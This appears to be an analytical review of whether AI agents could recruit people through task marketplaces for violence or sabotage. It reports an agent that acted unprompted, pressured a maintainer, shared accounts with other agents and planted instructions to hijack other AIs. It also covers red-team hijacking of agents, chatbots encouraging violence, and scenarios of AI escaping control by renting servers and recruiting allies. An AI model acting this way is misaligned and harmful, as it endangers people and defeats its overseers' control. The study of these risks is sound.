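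By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about a fifth) included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These are poor estimates of how often this would happen elsewhere. The filters were off, whereas they are on in the versions that companies sell to the public. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

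It is also uncertain how far the agent recognised that the maintainer was a real person, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). If the agent took everyone it met for part of the exercise, it might behave better in ordinary use. That would be somewhat reassuring about the model's inclinations but less so about the consequences, since the people it dealt with were real either way. The account so far comes from AISI itself, which declined interview requests from Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) and plans an independent review with METR.

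The incident is the strongest evidence that an agent with an ordinary assignment may decide, unprompted, to use people for something harmful. It is weaker evidence about whether this would work on taskers, because a maintainer routinely reviews strangers' code and could read exactly what the agent wanted approved. A tasker paid £20 to deliver a closed bag has no comparable way to inspect the job and no particular reason to try.

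### When an outsider takes over

The evidence on hijacked agents is less directly about physical harm, but it shows how readily an agent can take orders from the wrong person. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email, chat and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to make them fail. The agents took real actions, but in a laboratory environment. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands.

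In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague, to keep a made-up password secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pushing, it raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then ran the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. It had been careful enough to ask for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the researcher who wanted it done instead of its owner.

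Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. They also did not follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The researcher in this case made her request in a chat, which is not prompt injection. Obeying such a request is a related weakness, because in both the agent fails to distinguish what its user wants from what somebody else has written.

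The same agents showed very little initiative. They could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they kept going back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. An agent like that would be poor at organising a crime on its own, but an outsider could still use it to carry out a plan. The categories can also overlap. In AISI's incident, the misaligned Mythos 5 agent tried to hijack other AI systems by planting instructions where it reasoned they might pick them up and carry them out.

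Access to a task marketplace lets someone who hijacks an agent do more kinds of harm. A hijacked agent that only handles email can leak its user's secrets or send false messages to her contacts. If it can also hire people, the hijacker can send strangers to real places in her name and at her expense, and anyone who investigates will find her account first. She may be able to cancel a payment or switch off the agent, but neither step will necessarily stop a tasker who has already set out. A spending limit caps her losses but may not protect other people, because harmful jobs can be cheap.

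Mehta and Deshkumar observed no hijacked agents in their study of RentAHuman. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bounty posted by a hijacked agent may show no sign of the hijacking. Detecting it would probably require the agent's own records of what it read just before posting the job.

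## Would people carry out harmful acts for an AI?

An agent that is willing to organise an attack still needs somebody to carry it out. The open-source maintainer refused when the Mythos 5 agent applied pressure, and most people would presumably refuse if a stranger asked them outright to hurt someone. But an agent can ask many people and may need only one or two to agree. It can offer them money, argue with them, or become so important to them that they do what it suggests. Experiments give some idea of how money and argument might work, while the evidence on emotional attachment comes mainly from court cases. People who don't know what their job is for are a separate case because they haven't agreed to do harm.

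### Orders and pay

Krook sees payment as the advantage an agent has over a chatbot. Both run on the same kind of language model and can persuade or deceive, but only the agent can also pay people. It is hard to measure how much harm people would do for that money, because a direct test would offer strangers real payment for a real crime. No ethics committee would approve that, so researchers study milder wrongs.

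The closest experiments concern bosses rather than clients. Management researchers ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, to test whether people follow an unethical order less readily when it comes from an AI. In the first, 491 people imagined working in human resources at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for a personal assistant with a two-year-old child. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to change it to $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably miss more days of work. The supervisor was a senior HR specialist for some participants and an AI program for others, and in both cases controlled their evaluations, promotions and pay rises.

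On average, participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure to the human supervisor's, and 24% of the way to the AI's. An average participant who first proposed $1,000 would have ended at about $1,980 under the human and $1,760 under the AI. Individuals varied widely. The gap between the human and the AI is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it appeared consistently across the experiments, including one with real incentives.

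Participants most likely obeyed the AI less than the human because they thought it was less able to plan, understand and feel. The more of these abilities they saw in a supervisor, the further they followed its order. The gap in obedience was also widest among people who said they generally obey their bosses without question. Their habit of obedience seems to carry over only partly to an AI in the same role.

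People are slightly less willing to follow harmful orders from an AI than from a person, but they do still follow them. The difference depends on people knowing that the order comes from an AI, but on RentAHuman nearly every bounty listed a human client, including those that software had posted. In addition, the AI in the first experiment was a program for calculations and estimates. People might be more likely to obey an agent that chats fluently, because it may seem to have more of a mind.

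None of this comes very close to crime. The assistant was imaginary and nobody lost any pay. The participants were also playing employees with careers to protect, whereas a tasker who walks away from a £25 job loses only the £25. In other experiments, where a helper reported die rolls on someone else's behalf, human helpers obeyed explicit instructions to cheat far less often than language models did. If an agent hires a person to do something plainly wrong, the person may well be more likely than the agent to refuse.

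Task marketplaces offer some indirect evidence that people will commit minor offences for pay. The trade in fake accounts is older than RentAHuman and probably wouldn't have lasted if nobody took the work. But counts of job postings don't show who accepted the jobs or what those people thought they were doing. Prices on RentAHuman were mostly low, which suggests that clients didn't expect to pay for much risk. A person who knew he was risking prison would presumably want much more, and a very high fee for a simple errand is likely to make people suspicious. The strangers whom state services hire online for sabotage provide more direct evidence, though their handlers are human.

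### Talking people into it

A persuasive agent might not need to pay people much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. An agent would normally deal with a tasker by text too.

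The first experiment measured changes in opinion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something neutral did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

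Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly human speed and length in the second experiment, the models lost their lead over debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. The slower models also made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

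That last result is worrying when AI agents direct people, because an agent that lies about a job may be at least as convincing as an honest one. But using a lot of facts to change someone's view on tax policy is different from using them to persuade that person to set fire to a building. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were better at changing people's minds than at getting them to take political action.

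They therefore also tested an action. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, about three times as much.

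This is good evidence that an AI can get people to do something, but weak evidence that it can get them to commit crimes. The participants gave away pennies they had only just received, to a cause that few people object to. Donating harmed no one and carried no risk of arrest or shame. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation "consequential but low-stakes" and say that the results may differ when more is at stake.

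Most of the extra money Claude raised must have come from larger gifts by people who were willing to give something anyway. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and nobody could give more than £1, so the additional donors account for at most about 6p of the 14.7p difference. An agent recruiting for a crime has a harder task, because it must persuade people who would otherwise refuse. The opinion experiments are somewhat less reassuring on this point. After talking to an AI, 48% of the people who had initially opposed a position supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders, although changing their minds about a policy required no sacrifice from them.

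The participants had also agreed to take part and were being paid for their time. A tasker can close a long message about why he should do something alarming. The effects also faded. When researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading would matter little for a job done the same afternoon, but an agent preparing someone over a longer period would probably have to keep talking to them.

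### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Some people talk to an AI every day, and a few come to love it. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, a masked 19-year-old, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks, he had been confiding in Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika.

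*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes the case in detail, because the judge had to decide how ill Chail had been and how much he was to blame. Chail's plan predated Sarai by months. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and that year he applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

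Three days later, he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. He said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, according to messages the prosecution read in court (The Journal, 2023). Sarai answered "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

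But Sarai had also told him, on 11 December, that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. When he said on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, and then agreed that they would be united in death. The chatbot's replies seem to have been inconsistent about the plan and to have matched whatever he needed to hear at the time.

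The chatbot's replies seem to have helped both to motivate the attack and to end it. He told one psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. He told the police that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and then decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but two of them thought the app's encouragement could have mattered. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought he was particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought the app's supportive programming may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

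Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence. He gave weight to Chail's belief that he could reach Sarai through the app and would be with her after death, and to his sense of special purpose and identification with a Star Wars villain. He still held Chail significantly responsible, because Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

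Krook writes that the judge, Hilliard, found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, and he places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. The sentencing remarks support neither claim. The psychiatrists raised the effect of the encouragement, and Hilliard reported their views without finding that it had caused the offence.

### The lawsuit over Gemini

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot itself supplied the violent plan. His father sued Google in March 2026. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Gavalas was going through a divorce when he turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). According to the lawsuit, he came to see the chatbot's voice version as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse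 near Miami International Airport.

ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* adds that, according to the complaint, Gemini convinced him that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, and that his own father was a foreign intelligence asset. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini then guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and destroy all records and witnesses. In late September 2025, he went there armed with knives, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck he was supposed to intercept, but no truck came. He killed himself a few days later, and the lawsuit also blames Gemini for his death.

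Google said it was reviewing the claims and that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but conceded that its models are not perfect. These points don't really answer the allegations. The conversations lasted two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In that time a chatbot could easily have offered a hotline number on some days and a mission on others, and Sarai was about as inconsistent in three weeks.

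The case is before a federal court in California, and AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June 2026. No ruling on the claims seems to have been published, so they remain allegations. The complaint gives only the family's side, and their lawyers chose which messages to quote. If the complaint is broadly accurate, this case comes closer than Chail's to an AI directing a person, because Gavalas went armed to a real place for a purpose that Gemini had given him.

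O'Brien mentions two more recent cases. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her in 2025, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In the second case, an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had identified and banned the attacker's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered telling the police, but the attacker got around the ban with a second account. This case is about whether a company should report its users, and O'Brien gives no indication that ChatGPT proposed or encouraged the attack.

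### How often, and would it have happened anyway?

A handful of cases can show that something is possible but not how common it is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some of them will be psychotic, suicidal or planning violence whatever the chatbots do. The public cases are also a skewed sample, because they come to light when somebody dies or the police make an arrest. If a chatbot talks someone out of an attack, there is no trial or lawsuit to record it. But people may also have acted on a chatbot's suggestion without anyone learning of the connection. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than the cases suggest.

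It is just as hard to know what each person would have done without the chatbot. Chail had the motive, the target and the weapon before he met Sarai, so he might well have gone to Windsor anyway. He might also have given up earlier, or carried out the attack if Sarai had never told him that his purpose was to live. He wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. A human friend who knew as much might have seriously argued with him or called the police. The app may therefore have done some of its harm by replacing someone who would have objected.

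The argument that the chatbot made the difference is stronger for Gavalas, at least going by the lawsuit, which describes no violent plan before Gemini's. But if he was already becoming delusional for other reasons, he might have taken a mission from a television programme or a stranger's number plate. The complete conversations would help settle this, especially if they showed who first mentioned the airport.

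AI companies could do more than courts to establish how often this happens. They have records of the conversations, and OpenAI's detection of the attacker's account in Canada shows that they can find at least some of the violent ones. A company could count how often its models encourage or discourage users who describe a violent plan, although it would rarely learn what those users did next.

### Encouraging is not recruiting

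An agent organising an attack would have to do more than Sarai did, or than Gemini did as the lawsuit describes it. It would have to find people who were willing, able and in the right place, whereas both men started the conversations themselves. Sarai gave approval and affection, but Chail planned the attack, bought the weapon and chose the day. The lawsuit does attribute a plan to Gemini, but it was for an imaginary situation, with a robot and a truck that never appeared. Krook argues that if a chatbot can encourage a crime, a more advanced agent can do so too. That seems right, but encouragement is easier than recruiting people and planning a workable attack.

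Attachment is also an unreliable way to recruit people. It took weeks with Chail and about two months with Gavalas, and both were isolated or distressed. A person who does whatever an AI suggests because he has lost touch with reality may be dangerous, but he isn't dependable. Chail, for example, walked up to an armed officer and announced what he had come to do. Such behavior would be a serious problem for an attack that needs several people to do different things in the right order, but less of a problem for one that needs only one person and no exact timing.

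Payment works much faster and needs no relationship. It also gives the agent less influence over the person, since a paid tasker who becomes uneasy can leave without losing anything he cares about. An agent could try to combine payment with a relationship, for instance by being friendly to someone who already does regular work for it. The experiments on bosses and on persuasion each tested a single session with a stranger, so they provide little evidence about how a tasker would act after coming to trust a client over months of ordinary jobs.

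A human recruiter can hold only a few conversations at a time, while an AI agent can hold hundreds and succeed even if nearly all of them fail. But people who refuse can become witnesses. An agent that openly asked a thousand people to take part in an attack might find someone willing, and it would also give several hundred others a reason to call the police.

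## Which violent acts and attacks on infrastructure have been described?

Very few people have described how an AI agent might commit violence through hired strangers. Krook comes closest, but he leaves most of the subject to future research. He sketches a bank robbery and a terrorist plot in a few sentences each. He focuses on who would be guilty, so he doesn't examine whether either plan would work.

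Researchers in neighbouring fields have written more about physical harm from AI, but mostly not about AI agents that direct people. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with bodies, discusses deliberate violence carried out through robots. In its example, an attacker bypasses a robot's safety rules and makes it set off explosives or run into people. Research on cyberattacks mainly concerns what happens on computers, and research on biological weapons mainly concerns what an AI can teach someone who already wants such a weapon.

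The harms described in the literature fall into five rough groups: surveillance or intimidation of one person, assault or killing, attacks meant to kill many people, practical help for an AI that has escaped human control, and sabotage of infrastructure. The work a tasker would have to do varies widely. Photographing a house takes ten minutes and a phone, while helping to build a weapon takes skill, materials and time, and the tasker would find it hard not to notice what they were doing.

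### Watching or frightening one person

Surveillance is the harm closest to the work that clients on RentAHuman already pay for. Mehta and Deshkumar imagine four attacks, all deliberately vague, that are built from the kinds of bounty they found there. Two involve only accounts and false identities. In the third, an automated system hires people to confirm details about a place, such as who is there, whether outsiders can get in and when it opens. In the fourth, hired workers phone an organisation with a cover story and report what they learn, perhaps thinking the job is ordinary research.

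In the first of these, a tasker could tell the agent something it couldn't find online, such as whether a woman is at home this evening. Mehta and Deshkumar consider on-site jobs more serious because they connect an automated client to a person acting at a particular address. The telephone scenario adds less to what an agent can do, since agents can already make calls themselves, although a human caller may sound more trustworthy or cope better with an unexpected question.

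Mehta and Deshkumar saw only harmless versions of both scenarios. The calls in their data were about opening hours, and none of the bounties they describe asked who was in a building or how to get into it. The bounty for finding a named person in San Francisco came closer, but nobody knows why the client wanted that person found. Both scenarios also assume that the answers would be good enough to act on.

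Intimidation has one real precedent, though it involved no taskers. Krook cites a software developer who rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to his project. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him personally, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. An agent with a budget could in principle pay somebody to wait outside the developer's house, which most people would find much more frightening. There is no public record of an agent doing so.

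The most plausible scenario doesn't require a misaligned agent. Someone obsessed with a former partner can already hire a private investigator. An agent would mainly be cheaper, and the client wouldn't have to explain himself to a professional who might refuse the job.

### Assault and killing

Krook describes a bank robbery in which a user has an agent make the plan and hire people for transport and training. The user then robs the bank himself, so the agent doesn't need the hired people to carry out the robbery. They supply labour and skills that he lacks, and the agent saves him the trouble of finding them. A gang leader could recruit the same help by telephone, but more slowly.

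Krook says the scenario isn't merely hypothetical. He points to the man who set fire to a Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. But Krook doesn't mention ChatGPT hiring or approaching anyone. He also cites a BBC report that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time, and takes such cases as a sign that language models can already bring people into crime. They are better evidence that chatbots can encourage people, and Sarai also did no more than encourage Chail.

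An agent trying to have someone attacked, with no violent user to do it, would normally need a tasker who knew the job was an attack. It could also try to get a person to cause an injury unknowingly, but success would depend on how well it hid the task's purpose.

It is hard to hire someone who knows they will be committing an attack. They have to agree to hurt a stranger on written instructions from a client they have never met, and if they take the money and disappear, the client has little recourse.

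Krook observes that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to come up with another. The robbery in his own scenario succeeds without a change of plan, which may be the scenario's largest assumption. The WIRED reporter's flyer job fell through even though nobody involved was armed, frightened or trying to avoid the police. In a violent crime, an agent would have to learn about such problems from people who may be too busy to send a message, and then change the plan within minutes.

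### Attacks meant to kill many people

In Krook's example of a terrorist plot, a user talks an agent out of its safety rules, and the agent divides the preparations for an attack on a public event into a few legal errands. Krook uses the example to explain how a tasker could be innocent, which it does well, but it doesn't cover the whole attack. The errands produce goods and information, and somebody, presumably the user, still has to do the parts that could not pass for an errand. In that case, the taskers save a determined attacker some trips but are also witnesses to the preparations.

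Hands-on work matters more for biological and chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, finds that AI systems can give detailed instructions and help when a procedure goes wrong. On one test of solving virology laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, beat 94% of experts. But some specialists argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials, and to carry out complicated procedures.

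An agent with money could try to hire people for those steps, though this might help it less than expected. An unskilled tasker can sign for a parcel but can't do delicate laboratory work, and a trained biologist who could do the work is also the person most likely to recognise it. Commercial laboratories, on which Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario relied, do sell skilled work to strangers. One safeguard there is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. This screening examines the DNA being ordered, so it can catch a dangerous order from an agent as well as one from a person.

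In experiments in this field, a person directs the work and the AI assists. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI's help with people who have, for example, only the internet. They often use a harmless stand-in for the real task, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. These studies don't measure how well an AI could direct several people who didn't know what they were making.

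In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a future AI that might be good at directing people to cause physical harm. It would have no body but could order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans. Its workers might not need much training, because it could explain each step and correct their mistakes. Untrained workers are also easier to fool. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, so the AI might not need human workers for long.

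### Helping an AI that has escaped control

A tasker could also do something peaceful that turns out to be dangerous, such as renting a building for an AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The relevant abilities it lists include persuasion and earning or seizing money and computing power. An AI with these abilities would be in a good position to recruit people.

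In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes how AIs might use human allies. AIs that humans are trying to shut down would need servers that those humans can't reach or don't know about. In his account, the AIs win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once AIs are in charge, and the allies rent property and servers for them. The authorities would struggle to detect this because the property would officially belong to a human. From there the AIs could earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons. They might also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies. Other people could help without knowing it, for example by building robots that contain a hidden way for the AIs to take control.

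The essay assumes far more than an agent with a debit card. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. For the sake of argument, he also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity, and he calls the appendix that sets out these steps necessarily speculative. He also considers a world with few AIs, in which a single AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts to earn money. From outside, it might look like an ordinary group of financial traders renting computers.

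An AI may not need people for this. Karnofsky notes in a footnote that customers can generally rent server time without appearing in person, so an AI could pose as a customer. It would need people more if it wanted its own building, where somebody has to let in the electrician and replace broken parts. Anyone who can do that can also switch off the machines. An ally who joined under threat has good reason to switch them off or call the police, and one who joined for money might accept a higher offer from somebody else.

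In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. By August, the Singapore Consensus cited new research on AI systems that undermine human control and on highly autonomous agents in cyberattacks. The agents that shared accounts during AISI's July incident came slightly closer to such behavior, but AISI does not describe any agent that got a person to host it.

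The Singapore Consensus also warns that humans could deliberately release highly agentic AI systems, so an AI may not have to persuade anyone to release it. Someone who thinks an AI deserves its freedom, or who wants to see what happens, might offer it a server without being asked.

### Sabotage of infrastructure

Governments have considered AI and infrastructure for some time, though apparently with software and machines in mind. In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published guidelines on AI for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. DHS (2024) sorts the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and mistakes in how people design and use those systems. SecurityWeek reported that the first category includes using AI to plan, enhance or scale up physical attacks as well as cyberattacks.

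An agent that planned sabotage and hired people to carry it out would fit the first category, because planning is enough. But *Security Snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions only automated physical attacks that use autonomous systems, which are closer to attacks by a robot than to attacks by a hired person.

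The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the AI risk assessments that agencies had sent to the Department of Homeland Security for infrastructure sectors. None of the assessments measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was, so no agency could fully match protective measures to risks.

The International AI Safety Report has no separate chapter on infrastructure, but its chapter on cyberattacks helps explain what a hired person could contribute. Its main finding, summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, is that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long attacks with many stages. In research settings, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors unless a human stepped in. Bengio and colleagues add that tests can understate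 the real danger when a model fails at something a human could easily handle. They don't say the human must be an expert, and a hired person might be enough for some problems.

The finding quickly became dated. According to Krook, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, mostly without human direction, and had succeeded in a few cases. By August 2026, the Singapore Consensus was calling for continuous monitoring of Claude Mythos and similar systems, because they might power agents that carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own. If agents need less help with the digital part of an attack, a larger share of the help they still need will be with physical steps.

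A person at the site could help a cyberattack by correcting the attacker's mistakes about it. In GAO's covert tests, for example, a chatbot overlooked physical barriers that a passer-by might have noticed. Some control systems are also cut off from the internet, so an attacker can't reach them without a person inside. Physical damage also tends to last, because an operator can often restore software from a copy but has to repair or replace a broken machine.

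All of this depends on the agent finding the right person. Most taskers have no pass to a power station and wouldn't know what to do inside one. Employees and contractors have the access and knowledge, but they are also more likely to see what an odd request means, and they have careers to lose. Crude damage requires less knowledge, and the main difficulty is finding someone willing to do it. Human recruiters for state services have found such people online.

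Agents that operators run themselves could also cause harm. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, if agents around the world could act in high-stakes settings, a single faulty update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. The study describes the wider structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical so far, and recommends tracking which tools agents have and whether critical organisations use them.

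That scenario has no tasker, but one could easily be added. Suppose a water company uses an agent to schedule repairs. The agent already directs people who have keys and uniforms and expect to follow its instructions, so it wouldn't have to recruit anyone to cause harm if an outsider hijacked it or it made a mistake. DHS's categories for attacks on AI systems and for faulty use of them fit this case better than its category for attacks using AI. Hogan Lovells lists relying too much on AI among the faults that could disrupt infrastructure, and a repair crew that never questions the agent's schedule would be an example of such reliance.

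### Protecting sites and restoring service

Most protection against sabotage works whether or not an AI is involved. A locked gate, for example, stops a person sent by an AI as well as it stops a vandal. The gaps in the agencies' risk assessments are therefore somewhat less serious, because an operator can decide to improve a fence without estimating how likely an AI is to send an intruder.

Redundancy helps in a similar way, because planners normally design a power grid to keep supplying customers after it loses any one large component. Redundancy is never complete, and losing one site can still affect the local area, but a large blackout would usually require several failures at about the same time. An attacker would therefore have to coordinate several people, and there is little public evidence that AI agents can do this with strangers.

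Access control and staff vetting limit who can get near important equipment. A further DHS framework, issued later in 2024, recommends that cloud and computing companies vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access strictly and protect their data centres physically, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). These are recommendations, and Security Today noted that no comprehensive regulation existed at the time. Vetting a supplier also may not reveal much about a casual worker whom the supplier hires for a day.

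Vetting is also limited because it examines a person's past. An engineer with a clean ten-year record at a water plant could still carry out a harmful instruction because it seems to come from his manager. Requiring him to call the manager back on a number he already has would protect against this, whoever wrote the message. So would requiring a second person to approve unusual work. Both checks take time, and staff may start to skip them if nearly every unusual instruction turns out to be genuine.

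Operators could also use AI for defence, but they have to be more careful with it than attackers, who can often try again if a tool fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI security tools lack standard methods of quality assurance. This slows their adoption in critical sectors, where a tool that fails at the wrong moment may be worse than no tool at all.

When protection fails, the harm depends heavily on how long the service is down. Engineers may be able to restore service within days if a spare part is in a nearby warehouse, but customers may depend on temporary arrangements for months if a factory has to build the part to order. Backup generators at hospitals reduce the harm even if the outage lasts just as long.

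Spare equipment is expensive and mostly sits unused, so an operator may struggle to justify buying it to prepare for AI-organised sabotage, a threat that nobody has measured. It is easier to justify as insurance against storms, fires and ordinary breakdowns, and it also leaves the operator better prepared for sabotage, whether or not an AI organises it.

Protections such as fences around power stations do little for individuals. A tasker can still photograph somebody's front door, which is often legal, and the person who lives there may never find out who wanted the picture.

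## Can a harmful plan be hidden from the people who carry it out?

Someone who photographs a stranger's front door for £10 probably doesn't know what the picture is for. Task splitting, which divides a project into small, innocent-looking jobs, depends on this ignorance. If it worked perfectly, people could carry out a plan that almost everyone would refuse to join, without ever having agreed to it.

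There is no public record of an AI agent trying to hide a serious crime from the people carrying it out. But Russian and Iranian intelligence services have spent several years hiring strangers online for sabotage and spying, and courts, security services and researchers have recorded a good deal about what those strangers knew.

### Lawful errands

Krook compares the AI agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. The others learn just enough to do their own parts. Renting a van, for instance, is lawful and common. A tasker who rents one can't work out the plan, because only the combination of jobs would reveal it and he sees only his own. Criminal law would probably treat him as an innocent agent.

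A tasker who notices an odd detail may still have little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose that one van hire in a million is for an attack, and that the detail is a hundred times more common among attackers than among other clients. The chance that this client is an attacker is still only about one in ten thousand. A tasker who reported the client to the police would almost certainly be wrong, and the police would know that.

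Krook also imagines a user who gives a crime to a team of agents, each of which hires its own taskers. Splitting the work this way hides the plan from the taskers, and some of the agents might know only part of it. But some person or system has to divide up the work, and can hardly do so without knowing what it is for.

The harmful act itself is harder to disguise as an errand, but it is sometimes possible. LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram* says that Russia has tried several times to use children in Ukraine as suicide bombers without their knowledge.

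The people who sort and drive parcels for delivery companies don't normally know what is in them. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), mentions a plot to send explosive devices as DHL parcels, and says that one of the plot's couriers also moved other explosives between Lithuania, Germany and Poland. Polish authorities believe that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, meant to use these other explosives in attacks in 2024, including some during that summer's European football championship. In October 2025, Romania and Poland stopped a plan to post two incendiary parcels through a Ukrainian courier company and burn down its building in Bucharest, and detained three Ukrainians. ICCT doesn't report what the three thought they were sending.

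### The chance that nobody raises the alarm

Every tasker is a possible witness, so a plot divided in this way would still have human intervention points, meaning moments at which a person could notice it and stop it. Some people claim it would have none, which is wrong as stated. It is still unclear how likely any of the taskers would be to speak up.

Suppose, as a simple illustration rather than an estimate, that a plot needs *n* taskers, each independently raises the alarm with probability *p*, and one alarm is enough to stop it. The chance that all of them stay silent is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

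| Taskers | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

With 20 taskers, a plot would probably stay secret if each had a 1% chance of reporting it, but probably not if each had a 5% chance. For a 90% chance of secrecy, each tasker's chance of reporting it would have to be about 0.5%.

Splitting a plan into smaller jobs reveals less to each person, which lowers *p*, but it also requires more people, which raises *n*. When *p* is small, the chance that nobody reports the plan depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of reports. Dividing the work among twice as many people helps the plotter only if each person becomes less than half as likely to report it.

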